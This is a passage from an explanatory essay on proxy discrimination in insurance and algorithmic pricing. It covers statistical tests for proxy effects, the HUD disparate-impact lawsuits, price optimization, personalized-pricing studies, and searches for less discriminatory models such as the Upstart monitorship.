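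Under the usual formula for the standard error of the shift, none of the 34 insurers had a significant result. That formula treats the two regressions as if they came from independent samples. Both use the same quotes, so their coefficients are positively correlated, and the difference between them varies much less than the formula implies. Huang and Hooker's formula accounts for this correlation, and its standard errors were 92% smaller on average. For Metropolitan Property & Casualty, the coefficient moved by 12.5%, a shift of 1.3 standard errors under the usual formula and almost 16 under Huang and Hooker's.

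With the corrected formula, all 34 shifts were significant, and 16 insurers also exceeded the 10% minimum. The paper gives this count as 16 in its abstract, results and conclusion, but as 17 in two other passages. One of those passages describes the 17 as insurers that went from non-significant to significant, which was true of all 34. The full list of results supports 16.

The statistical correction is convincing, but the substantive finding is much weaker than it looks from the count. Huang and Hooker tested the area's loss cost (the average payout per insured car) because the public data contained no other rating variable. Loss cost is itself a measure of risk, and they treat it as a legitimate control in their test of price gaps. Nobody would ordinarily call average claims a proxy for race just because claims are higher in minority neighborhoods.

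The test also used quotes instead of claims. A shift appeared because the regression left out most of each insurer's tariff. It included only area losses and yes-or-no indicators for Chicago and for mostly minority ZIP codes. By the rule for omitted variables, each shift then equals the insurer's conditional price gap multiplied by a number that depends only on the ZIP codes. The published results fit this closely, with each insurer's shift about 9% of the coefficient that measures its price gap. The test therefore mostly repeats the finding that prices are higher in minority areas than area losses would predict.

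Whether an insurer was flagged depended heavily on how strongly its quotes followed area losses. State Farm Mutual had a conditional gap of 25% but was not flagged, because its shift was only 7.4% of the original coefficient. USAA Casualty had a gap of less than 10% and was flagged with a shift of 11.5%. Its quotes hardly responded to area losses (about 0.7% higher where losses were 10% higher, compared with 2.7% for State Farm), so a small shift was a large share of a small coefficient. This ranking is close to wrong if the purpose is to find the insurers whose variables do the most to reconstruct race.

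A regulator could run a much better version of the test using each company's own claims and actual rating variables. Huang and Hooker's standard error formula would matter there too, because two regressions on the same claims, like two on the same quotes, are not independent.

### Measuring the proxy effect in a whole price

Instead of testing one coefficient at a time, Lindholm and colleagues' 2026 paper measures how far a complete set of prices is from the nearest set without proxy discrimination. They count a set of prices as free of proxy discrimination if it consists of a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of the group-specific expected costs. The weights must be the same for every customer, cannot be negative, and may add up to at most one. The measure is then:

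> PD = variance of (actual price − nearest proxy-free price) ÷ variance of actual price

PD ranges from zero to one. In the urban and rural example, the nearest proxy-free prices are $550 and $350, so the actual prices are $30 too high in urban areas and $30 too low in rural areas. Dividing the variance of these differences (900) by the variance of the actual prices (16,900) gives a PD of about 0.05. Because PD squares the differences, a proxy effect that makes up 23% of the price difference between territories scores only about 5%, which is lower than most people would expect.

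An auditor can calculate PD without seeing the pricing formula, which helps when the formula is secret or very complicated. But the auditor still needs each group's expected costs, and estimating them requires claims data with the protected trait recorded for at least some customers.

Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to car insurance data from a large multinational company, with 41,608 claims from around the turn of the century. The company recorded each policyholder's ethnicity, in five categories, to monitor who was buying insurance, but did not use it in pricing. One group made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 for the others.

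For the unaware price, PD was 0.0028. PD is a squared measure, so its square root gives the typical proxy distortion, which was about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. The researchers regard that as material, partly because the distortion was concentrated in a few places and was largest for drivers aged about 20 in the high-claims group. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the unaware price and 5.3% of the variation in the discrimination-free price, so most of the disparity remained after the correction, as in the worked example.

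The method can divide PD among the rating variables. One variable, which the researchers anonymized for commercial reasons, contributed the most. Its most common value applied to 61% of the high-claims group and to more than 80% of every other group. Some variables contributed negatively, meaning they reduced the proxy effects of others. An insurer that removed one of these to make its pricing fairer could worsen the proxy problem.

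One weakness of PD as a legal test is that it counts every price difference that expected costs do not explain, even if the difference is unrelated to a protected trait. Suppose an insurer charges more to customers who never shop around, and these customers are equally common in every group and cost no more to insure. The surcharge would raise PD even though it is not a proxy for a protected trait.

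The measure can also miss a proxy effect. If A instead makes up 20% of urban drivers and 80% of rural ones, the unaware prices become $520 and $380, while the discrimination-free prices are still $550 and $350. Rural drivers now pay $30 extra because they are likely to belong to A, and A's average price is $408 instead of $390. PD is still zero because the unaware prices equal 70% of the discrimination-free prices plus a fixed $135, a combination the definition permits. Lindholm and colleagues note that an auditor examining only unaware prices could require the weights to add up to one and drop the fixed amount. This stricter version would detect the effect, and it seems the better choice for a regulator concerned about reconstruction of the protected trait.

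Abootalebi and colleagues tested their two-channel method on two insurance datasets, with sex as the protected trait, and found weak but detectable proxy effects in both. Such a finding can help an insurer as well as a critic, because it limits how large an effect the critic can claim.

### Why reviewing variables one at a time breaks down

Regulators usually assess variables individually. Colorado's draft tested each external variable separately, and New York's proposed circular letter of January 2024 asked insurers to identify the variables that "cause differences in outcomes" for protected classes. This approach works reasonably well for a tariff with ten or twenty factors, but badly for a model with hundreds of inputs, because small proxy effects can add up while the legitimate effects cancel out.

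Suppose a model uses many yes-or-no facts about customers' shopping. Half of them raise expected claims by $10 each and half lower them by $10. Each fact also makes a customer half a percentage point more likely to belong to a group whose members cost $100 more, so a model that leaves out group membership adds 50 cents for each fact. The coefficients become $10.50 and –$9.50 instead of $10 and –$10. These shifts are all about 5%, so a test that flags only shifts of at least 10% would pass every variable. But a customer with 30 facts of each kind pays $30 more than someone with none, and all of the difference is a proxy effect because the legitimate effects cancel.

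Prince and Schwarcz point out that banning the most obvious proxies can make review even harder, because the model then relies on less intuitive ones.

Learned representations also replace named variables with unnamed numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from complex data, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, for another model to use. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, describes a study in which embeddings of street-view images improved predictions of how often homes would have claims for sewer backup and water damage. Such images could plausibly contain information about roofs and drainage, and also about who lives in a neighborhood. Blier-Wong notes that an individual coordinate of an embedding may have no identifiable meaning. In that case, knowing that the coordinate has a large coefficient doesn't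 help a reviewer decide whether it is a proxy.

The coordinates are also partly arbitrary. In a linear pricing model, an insurer can combine them into a new set of the same size that contains the same information. The refitted model gives every customer the same price, but its coefficients are different, and they shift by different amounts when the protected trait is added to the regression. An insurer could therefore change which coordinates fail the test without changing anyone's premium. Even for an honest insurer, the results would depend on how the network happened to arrange its output.

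One way to deal with this is to measure how well all the inputs together predict the protected trait. Huang and Hooker describe this as a complementary test that depends less on the form of the pricing model but supports a weaker conclusion. Accurate prediction shows that a model could reconstruct the trait, but not that it does so when setting prices. In the urban and rural example, territory identifies a driver's group correctly 80% of the time, but it would have no proxy effect if the groups cost the same to insure.

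Comparing the complete unaware price with the complete discrimination-free price avoids both problems. The comparison does not depend on the number of inputs, what they mean or how the network arranges them. A regulator can use it to measure how much each customer pays because of inferred group membership, but not to identify which input to ban. A model built on embeddings may have no such input, and the practical choice is then to change how the insurer calculates the price or to accept its justification for the current price.

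## Justifying the price by risk, cost or demand

A company that cannot remove a price gap, or does not want to, has to justify it. The evidence it needs depends on which parts of the price cause the gap. Suppose a home insurer charges Black customers an average of $200 a year more than white customers. Of that gap, $120 reflects higher expected claims, $30 reflects expenses, and $50 comes from larger markups on customers who seem unlikely to leave. Proof that the insurer predicts claims accurately would justify at most the $120, and the insurer would need separate reasons for the $30 and the $50.

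### The insurers' case for pricing by risk

Insurers argue that predicting claims is reason enough to use a variable. NAMIC describes insurance as a "risk transfer system" and accuses HUD of trying to turn it into a tool for political policymaking.

The economic argument for pricing by risk is that charging everyone the same price makes low-risk customers subsidize high-risk ones and gives them a reason to leave. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have new roofs and expected claims of $600, while the other half have old roofs and expected claims of $1,000. If the insurer ignores roofs and charges everyone $800, owners of new roofs pay $200 toward other people's claims. A rival that asks about roofs can offer them $650. As they leave, the first insurer has to raise its price toward $1,000, because most of its remaining customers have old roofs. Economists call this adverse selection, and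 insurers warned HUD that it would follow if the law stopped them from using accurate risk factors.

This explains why an insurer can't safely be the only one to drop a variable. It is a weaker argument against a ban that covers every insurer, since no rival could then make the $650 offer. Owners of new roofs might buy less coverage, but mortgage lenders generally require them to have some. These owners would still pay $200 more than they cost to insure, which is a valid objection to a ban even if the market keeps working. A lawsuit is riskier for the insurer than a ban, because a judgment against one company leaves its rivals free to keep using the variable.

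### The suits against HUD

HUD's 2013 disparate-impact rule applied to home insurance and had no exemption for pricing by risk. Three trade groups sued HUD over it that year. NAMIC and the American Insurance Association, which later dropped out, filed in Washington. The Property Casualty Insurers Association of America (PCI), which has since become part of APCIA, filed separately in Chicago.

NAMIC won at first, when Judge Richard Leon ruled in 2014 that the Fair Housing Act did not allow disparate-impact claims, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in *Inclusive Communities* several months later. NAMIC then argued that HUD's rule went beyond the limits the Supreme Court had set. HUD changed the rule and changed it back before the court could decide. Leon (2023), in *N.A. of Mut. Ins. Cos. v. U.S. Dep't of Hous. & Urban Dev*, called this "a case study in government by rulemaking." In September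 2023 Leon ruled for HUD, rejecting all four of NAMIC's claims, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case* (2023).

PCI asked for an exemption, or at least a safe harbor, for practices based on risk. In 2014 Judge Amy St. Eve found that HUD had not taken the request seriously enough. HUD had said that insurers could defend their practices at the justification step, but she reasoned that this would help them little if they had to keep defending the same practices against plaintiffs who had no chance of winning. HUD's explanation had filled half a page. It wrote eight pages about insurance on its second attempt, in 2016, and seventeen on its third, in 2023. Pallmeyer (2024), in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Todman*, held that this was enough and ruled for HUD.

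The insurers argued that no substitute for a rating variable could really serve the same purpose, because it would measure a different risk. For example, roof age and distance from a fire hydrant both predict claims, but an insurer that replaces roof age with hydrant distance stops pricing for old roofs. PCI concluded that insurers would have to give up many, perhaps most, of their risk-based practices.

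HUD replied that its rule lets insurers keep objective, risk-based practices if no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. It also doubted that every practice insurers call risk-based is based on risk. Insurers had once refused to cover homes in minority neighborhoods because of the homes' age, value or location, and HUD cited data showing that the risk of loss did not justify these restrictions. In a 1997 consent decree, Nationwide agreed to revise its policies on homes' maximum age and minimum value. The *Dehoyos* settlement required Allstate to change its credit-scoring formula to reduce the formula's effect on minority customers. In an appeals court brief, the National Fair Housing Alliance also denied that insurers set rates by "purely objective risk-sorting" (NFHA (2024)).

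Pallmeyer accepted that insurers' practices differ in how much they depend on risk. Even underwriting and rate-setting, which aim to be objective, leave room for business judgment. Some factors at the core of the industry may be the only cost-effective way to price a policy even if they correlate with race, and HUD denied that its rule threatened their use. An insurer with good data on such a factor would therefore have a strong defense even under HUD's rule, which the industry fought for a decade.

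The court decided only that HUD had given a reasonable explanation. It did not decide whether any particular variable was justified, and it found some of HUD's evidence weak. HUD had argued that insurance markets survived in Connecticut, California and Ohio, where state law allows similar claims, but the court thought three states were too few to prove much. It also found no support for HUD's comparison with mortgage lending. PCI relied on statements its members had made years earlier and offered no new evidence of what the rule had cost them. After ten years of litigation, neither side had shown how disparate-impact liability would affect premiums.

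HUD knew of no disparate-impact claim against an insurer that had gone to trial on the merits, so the justification remains largely untested. It may be hard to test at all in Illinois and neighboring states, where a 1999 appeals decision based on the McCarran-Ferguson Act limits how far federal judges can examine whether an insurer's practices are actuarially sound. If courts read that decision broadly, an insurer could defend a price as actuarially sound and then object when the plaintiff asks the court to verify it.

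### The stalled appeals

NAMIC and PCI both appealed. NAMIC warned of an "avalanche of litigation" over legitimate practices, some of which state regulators require, according to Insurance Law Alert (2025). At the November 2024 hearing, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington called part of NAMIC's case "bogus," objecting to its claim that it was challenging the rule as a whole, according to Law360's *National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies v. HUD, et al*. After the change of administration in January 2025, HUD asked the court to pause the appeal, and NAMIC did not object. In December 2025, HUD was still telling the court that it planned to reconsider the rule.

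The appeals court in Chicago heard PCI's case in January 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the insurers, arguing that the rule exceeded the limits in *Inclusive Communities* and interfered with state regulation (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Todman* (2024)). One judge found it odd that PCI was attacking the whole rule, since deciding the case would take "a 50-state survey" (Bott (2025), in *7th Circ. Mulls Preemption Of HUD's Disparate-Impact Rule*).

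Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. If HUD withdraws its rule, the court will almost certainly dismiss NAMIC's appeal as moot, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From ‘Disparate Impact’ Liability*. The same arguments would then come up again in customers' individual suits under the Act, without a ruling from either appeals court.

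### What accurate prediction proves

*Griggs* required hiring criteria to be related to the job. If the equivalent requirement for insurers is that a variable predict claims, almost every variable in a fitted model will pass the test. Critics of the insurers' position therefore ask for more than a correlation with losses.

One objection is that the predictive power may come from the protected trait. The three clues in the earlier example accurately predict a cost of $950, but only because they indicate membership in a group with higher costs. An insurer that used race openly could produce equally good statistics, but their accuracy would not be a defense under a law that forbade pricing by race.

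The Supreme Court rejected a defense of this kind in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department required women to contribute about 15% more than men to their pensions because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Court held that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. The department openly used sex to set contributions, so *Manhart* was a disparate-treatment case and does not directly control a claim about a neutral variable. The Court also noted that equal contributions would favor women as a group, but did not think this made equal contributions unlawful.

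Still, it would be strange if an insurer could not use race but could justify using a variable that helped predict claims only by revealing race. HUD's rule requires the interest behind a practice to be "nondiscriminatory" as well as substantial and legitimate, so a plaintiff could argue that estimating someone's race to predict their claims does not qualify. No court appears to have decided this question for an insurance price.

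This objection is strong against a pure proxy but much weaker against credit scores. The FTC found that a tenth of the scores' effect on Black drivers came from race, ethnicity or neighborhood income. An insurer could concede that tenth and still have a strong actuarial case for the rest.

Another objection is that a surcharge can exceed the difference in cost. Suppose an insurer's data show that homes with old roofs cost 10% more to insure, but the insurer charges their owners 25% more. On an $800 premium, the data support only $80 of the $200 surcharge. Insurers can have reasons to depart from the data, for instance when they have few claims of a certain kind, and many states let them use "judgment factors" to override the actuarial calculation. But the insurer then has to defend the judgment behind the other $120, which the correlation between roofs and claims does not justify.

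The housing rule also asks whether the challenged practice is necessary, which is a narrower question than whether insurers may price by risk. Statistical significance is poor evidence of necessity because, as with price gaps, a large insurer can find it for trivial differences. The insurer should have to show how much worse its predictions become when it removes the variable and refits the model. If other variables provide nearly the same information, the insurer hardly needs the variable, even though it predicts claims.

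Insurers could reasonably reply that small improvements add up, and that each variable in a hundred-variable model might look unnecessary on its own. This reply is persuasive when someone challenges the whole model, but it doesn't help much when a plaintiff has identified one variable that accounts for a large share of the racial gap and little of the model's accuracy.

### Expenses and lender discretion

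Expenses can justify a price difference if they differ between customers. A 15% commission costs the insurer more on a larger premium, so it is fair to charge for it as a percentage. Other expenses, such as issuing a policy, are about the same for everyone. Suppose these average $100 per customer, expected claims average $1,000, and the insurer recovers the expenses by adding 10% of each customer's expected claims to the price. A customer with expected claims of $1,500 then pays $150 toward these expenses, and one with expected claims of $500 pays $50. If a minority group has higher expected claims, the percentage charge widens the price gap even though these expenses are no higher for that group. A flat $100 charge would recover the same total.

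Lenders can also point to the cost of raising money and the risk of default, but in the Ally case the buy rate already accounted for the borrower's risk. Paying dealers for arranging loans is a legitimate purpose, but it does not explain why the payment should depend on how much extra interest a borrower accepts. Matching a competing offer is a plausible business reason for a dealer to cut a customer's markup, and an examiner can check it if the dealer kept a record of the offer. Without such records, the lender can only defend dealer discretion in general, even though dealers may have used it for very different reasons.

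### Price optimization: charging more to customers who stay

Price optimization means setting a price partly by predicting how customers will respond to it. Many companies do this in some form, but it is controversial in insurance because two customers with the same expected claims can get different prices.

Suppose two customers each cost an insurer $800 a year, including expenses. One rarely compares prices and the other does so every year. The insurer estimates how likely each is to renew at $900 and at $1,000, then multiplies that probability by its margin:

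| Customer | Chance of renewing at $900 | Expected profit | Chance of renewing at $1,000 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely compares prices | 95% | $95 | 90% | $180 |
| Compares prices every year | 90% | $90 | 40% | $80 |

The insurer earns most by charging the first customer $1,000 and the second $900. Both customers have the same expected claims, so those can't justify the $100 difference. The adverse-selection argument doesn't apply either, because the customer who pays more is not a worse risk.

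The company would have to defend the difference as a way to increase profit or keep customers. A business is entitled to make money, but if higher profit were always enough, a company could justify almost any price customers would pay. The defendant in a housing case also has to show that the practice is necessary to its interest, but insurers long sold policies without estimating each customer's willingness to leave. That makes price optimization one of the easier targets for a disparate-impact claim, if the plaintiff can prove a disparity.

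The disparity is difficult to show because price optimization harms a protected class only if its members get larger markups, which depends on whether they shop around less or have fewer insurers to choose from. Pallmeyer noted that HUD had used price optimization as an example without explaining how it leads to discriminatory effects. The example still helped HUD by showing that insurers themselves depart from actuarial prices when it suits them.

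State insurance regulators can object to price optimization without proving a racial disparity, because the older cost standard does not depend on protected classes. Maryland's regulator issued a bulletin against price optimization in 2014, and more than a dozen other states followed. In a 2015 white paper, the NAIC advised regulators to consider whether prices are unfairly discriminatory if they depend on an individual's sensitivity to price or likelihood of shopping around. Insurers still have some room, because states define price optimization differently and many accept temporary caps that protect customers from a sudden increase when an insurer changes its rates.

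A cap can also hide price optimization, as The Markup and Consumer Reports found in a 2020 investigation of Allstate. In 2013 the company had asked Maryland to approve a new way of moving existing car insurance customers toward premiums based on an updated estimate of their risk. The filing included data on more than 90,000 customers. Customers whose premiums were too high according to Allstate's own risk model would have received a cut of at most 0.5%. Those whose premiums were too low would have faced increases of up to 5% in most cases, but up to 20% for some who were already paying the most.

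Suppose two customers were each paying $1,000, and the risk model calculated their correct premiums as $800 and $1,200. Under the plan, the first would save no more than $5 instead of $200, while the second could pay up to $200 more. Protecting customers from sudden changes might explain a slow increase, but it does not explain withholding a discount well. Maryland rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory.

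The investigation is strong evidence of how Allstate's proposal would have worked, because it used the company's own figures for actual customers. It does not directly show a racial gap, since the filing did not record race and the plan never took effect in Maryland. The journalists also inferred the pattern from the proposed prices, without seeing the formula Allstate used to predict which customers would stay.

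### Personalized prices for goods and rides

Personalized retail prices mostly reflect demand, so they would be hard to justify by cost. But few laws require a retailer to justify them, since Section 1981 and, in general, California's Unruh Act require proof of intentional discrimination. New Jersey and Washington, D.C. are exceptions. New Jersey's 2025 rules apply the disparate-impact test to places of public accommodation, including shops, and D.C.'s Human Rights Act covers practices with a discriminatory effect. There appears to be no ruling on a personalized retail price under either.

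Evidence on race and personalized prices is also scarce. In 2015 ProPublica studied what the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged for online SAT tutoring. Customers had to enter a ZIP code to see a price. ProPublica collected prices for ZIP codes across the country and compared them with census data. The same package cost between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on the ZIP code, and Asian people were almost twice as likely as non-Asian people to live where the company quoted a higher price. High-income areas also tended to get higher prices, but the pattern for Asian residents remained in some lower-income areas.

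The company said its prices reflected the cost of doing business and competition in each local market. The cost explanation is weak for online tutoring, unless the company paid tutors more in some places. Local competition is a more plausible explanation, and would make the prices demand-based. The journalists did not find that the company intended to charge Asian customers more, and a customer suing under Section 1981 would have to prove that intent.

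The study is convincing about the prices on the website, because anyone who entered the same ZIP code got the same quote. It does not show what Asian customers paid on average, because the journalists had no data on who bought the tutoring. It also concerns pricing by area, which is much less individual than pricing based on someone's browsing or purchase history.

In a 2021 paper, Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan studied about 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago, which requires companies such as Uber and Lyft to publish anonymized trip data, including fares and approximate locations. They compared the price per mile with the demographics of the neighborhoods where trips started or ended. Prices were higher for neighborhoods with more non-white residents, with a combined effect of about 0.32 standard deviations, and for poorer neighborhoods. But they were also higher for neighborhoods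 with younger and better-educated residents, and the link with age was the strongest, at 0.69.

These results show a geographic pattern but provide little evidence about its cause. The data contain no information about riders, so a white commuter's fare for a trip out of a mostly Black neighborhood counts toward that neighborhood's fares. Trip length can also distort a price per mile. If every ride costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $3 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.80 a mile. A neighborhood whose residents take shorter trips would therefore show a higher price per mile under the same tariff. The researchers also couldn't see how many drivers were nearby when a customer asked for a ride. A shortage of drivers could raise fares for everyone in a neighborhood without any use of personal data.

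A court might accept such a shortage as a justification, because higher fares attract drivers and reduce waiting times. It should be less willing to accept a higher fare for a customer whose past behavior suggests they will pay it. The Chicago data cannot distinguish between these cases, but the companies' records could.

### Disclosure laws and the FTC's demands

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires companies that set prices by algorithm from a customer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a free-speech challenge from retailers. It exempts insurers, many financial companies, and ride-hailing companies that use location data only to calculate a fare from the distance and duration of a trip.

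The notice tells customers that their data affected the price, but not which data the company used or what other people paid. A customer who sees it has a reason to compare prices with a friend, but no way to detect a gap between racial groups.

New York's protected-class clause goes further by restricting the use of data about protected traits in setting prices. It is clearly relevant to a shop that buys a list of customers' ethnicities and prices accordingly. How it applies to an unaware price is less clear. If a model uses an address and a purchase history, someone would have to decide whether those count as protected-class data because together they reveal race. A seller could also comply with the clause and still have a large price gap, because the clause restricts the data a company uses, while the disparate-impact test starts from the prices customers pay.

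Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others*, reports that legislators in at least 30 states considered bills on pricing in 2026, including some on algorithmic and personalized prices. Some laws on algorithmic pricing deal with problems other than price differences between customers. A California law in force since January 2026, for example, covers competitors that use a common pricing algorithm, which can raise prices for everyone equally.

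The federal government has so far asked for information. On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies (Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target) to explain whether and how they use personal data to set prices, according to Wenk (2026), *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*. The agency wants to know whether the companies charge people different prices for the same product because of their personal data or membership in a loyalty program. It is also examining how some of the companies set gig workers' pay. It can go to court if a company refuses to answer.

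Several of the companies deny personalizing prices. Delta told Durbin that it has never used, and does not plan to use, fares that target individuals based on personal data. JetBlue said that demand and seat availability determine its fares, and that all customers have access to the same fares. Walmart's chief executive had said in September that the company does not set prices by income, shopping history or willingness to pay.

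Target said, more narrowly, that it does not use personal information to *raise* prices based on who customers are, where they live or when they shop. This does not rule out personalized discounts, which can have the same effect. If a shop lists an item at $10 and sends a $2 coupon to half its customers, the other half pay $2 more, although the shop has not raised anyone's price. An investigator who looked only at list prices would miss the difference.

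Even the broader denials would not rule out a disparate impact. An airline that offers everyone the same fare at a given moment can still charge one group more on average if that group tends to book later, when fares are higher. To measure such a gap, the FTC would need the prices people paid and an estimate of their race. The companies' answers could show how they set prices without providing either.

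## Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A company that justifies its price can still lose at the last step of the disparate-impact test if another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm. In Duke Power's time, the alternative to an aptitude test was another test, and nobody knew how it would perform until people had taken it. Alternatives to a pricing model are much easier to test, because anyone with the data can refit the model with other variables or settings and compare each version's accuracy and price gap with the original's.

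### Why equally accurate models can produce different gaps

Many models can predict an outcome about equally well while treating individuals differently, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. One model approves four men and two women. It wrongly approves a man who would default and wrongly rejects a woman who would repay. Another model makes one mistake of each kind, but both involve men, so it approves three men and three women. Each model approves six people and is right about eight of the ten, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

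Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists. They acknowledge that the improvement may be small, especially if the original model makes few mistakes, because there are then few to redistribute.

The argument needs adjusting for prices. If a model already makes the best possible predictions from its variables, any other set of prices based on those variables is less accurate. In the urban and rural example, the best predictions were $580 and $320, and the discrimination-free prices of $550 and $350 are each $30 off. But individual claims vary far more than that. If their standard deviation is $3,000, the change adds 900 to an average squared error of about 9 million, or 0.01%, so an insurer testing both models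 on real claims could easily fail to tell which was more accurate.

### How to run a search

A company looking for an alternative can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a measure of accuracy and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results.
2. Build candidate models. The company can drop or replace variables, change the model's settings, or give some customers more weight when fitting it. It can also add a fairness penalty.
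3. Calculate each candidate's accuracy and price gap on data that played no part in building it.
4. Choose the candidate with the smallest gap among those within the tolerance, and check it again on another set of fresh data.
5. Record the candidates, the results and the reason for stopping.

A fairness penalty changes what the fitting procedure tries to minimize:

> prediction error + λ × (price gap)²

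If λ is zero, the result is the ordinary model. A larger λ gives a smaller gap and usually a less accurate model.

The car insurer in the earlier example charges Black customers an average of $100 a year more than white customers. Suppose it measures accuracy with a Gini index, which is higher when a model better ranks customers by their claims, and will accept a 1% drop in that index.

| Candidate | Gini index | Price gap |
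|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.300 | $100 |
| Credit history removed | 0.285 | $75 |
| Credit history replaced by recorded mileage | 0.301 | $80 |
| Small fairness penalty | 0.298 | $65 |
| Large fairness penalty | 0.270 | $20 |

The insurer would choose the small penalty, which leaves a gap of $65. If it would accept no loss, it would choose the mileage model, which leaves a gap of $80.

The accuracy measure matters as much as the tolerance. If the insurer had used squared error, a 1% tolerance would have allowed almost any alternative. In the urban and rural example, charging everyone $450 raises squared error by only 0.2%, even though it eliminates pricing by territory.

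Lenders already run such searches, but not uniformly. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on 35 interviews with people who work in fair lending. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. Others did much less, and participants blamed some of the variation in testing on the lack of clear guidance from regulators.

Black and colleagues point out that developers already compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so they can look for a less discriminatory version at little extra cost by recording the disparity of each. Changing what the model predicts can also help. Researchers working with U.S. tax data reduced disparities in audits by predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether a taxpayer had cheated.

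### What a search can and cannot prove

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more exact method than trying many candidate models. The user limits how often the model may approve people who default and reject people who would repay. An optimization program then finds the linear model with the smallest disparity within those limits. A plaintiff could offer that model as a less discriminatory alternative. If the program proves that no better linear model exists, the lender could use that proof in its defense, although the proof would cover only linear models and the data in question.

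Good results on existing data do not establish that an algorithm is a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. A very flexible model can produce similar results by memorizing its data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by how a court could reasonably expect it to perform on future applicants. An expert who replaces a simple regression with a huge neural network would need evidence beyond better results on the company's old records.

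They also tested a simple search on census data, using models that predicted who earned more than $50,000. They retrained each kind of model on 100 random samples, picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates between two groups, and tested it on fresh data. Compared with the average version, the gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller for a decision tree and about 1 point smaller for a random forest, which combines many trees. The selected random forest was also slightly more useful to the company. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no statistically significant improvement.

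Accuracy and equality necessarily conflict only when a model is already highly accurate, although companies often argue that the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 of the first and 60 of the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Equal approval rates require at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200, which limits accuracy to 90%. If the lender's current model is right 80% of the time, that limit leaves room for one that is more accurate and approves both groups at the same rate. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they caution that such an alternative can exist in theory even if no usable model achieves it.

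Finding the least discriminatory model has been proved to be NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case quickly. A company with complete information about its applicants could still get very close to the best answer. If the law counts only meaningful improvements, the difficulty of finding the perfect model is a weak reason not to search.

### Who should have to search

Black and colleagues argue that the company should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives, because a model is hardly "necessary" if an equally good one would do less harm. They cite *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), in which a federal appeals court required an employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Supreme Court said that the plaintiff could search for alternatives after the employer had justified its test.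 Black and colleagues reply that the Court never rejected the *Lorillard* approach.

The argument that a company must search for a less discriminatory alternative is a weak reading of current federal law, since Title VII and HUD's rule both leave it to the plaintiff to show that one exists. But it is persuasive as a proposal, because the company has the data, the model and the staff to do the search. New York's insurance guidance and New Jersey's housing rules already come close to requiring one.

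Black and colleagues would let a court treat a company's rejection of a fairer model as evidence against the company. The random forest experiment is a good reason for caution, because the version with the smallest gap during the search also had the smallest gap on fresh data in only 37% of trials. Even an honest search will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging past conduct by the data the company had before it used the model. But a court deciding what the company should do next has less reason to ignore newer data.

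The law is also unclear about how well an alternative must perform. Some courts in employment cases have required it to be "equally effective," a standard HUD declined to adopt for housing in 2013. In its cases against Honda and Toyota over dealer markups, the CFPB suggested three alternative policies, each of which would have cost the lender some interest revenue.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of a search for a less discriminatory alternative to a credit model in use concerns Upstart, a platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans. Its model used information about borrowers' education. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could harm borrowers of color. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

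The monitor compared approval rates and interest rates between groups. It required a search for alternatives if a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's. The approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, which triggered the search. The gaps in interest rates stayed below the monitor's separate threshold.

The search covered many combinations of Upstart's variables and many model settings, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022). The monitor ruled out candidates that created a significant new disparity for another group. To decide how much accuracy Upstart could be expected to give up, the monitor looked at the model's average error across several subsets of Upstart's data. It calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points, and accepted any alternative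 whose average error was no more than 10 points higher.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval rate for Black applicants relative to white applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 90% |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | –3.6% | –12.2% |
| Within the monitor's range? | Yes | No |

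The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions were exactly right, which the monitor knew was false.

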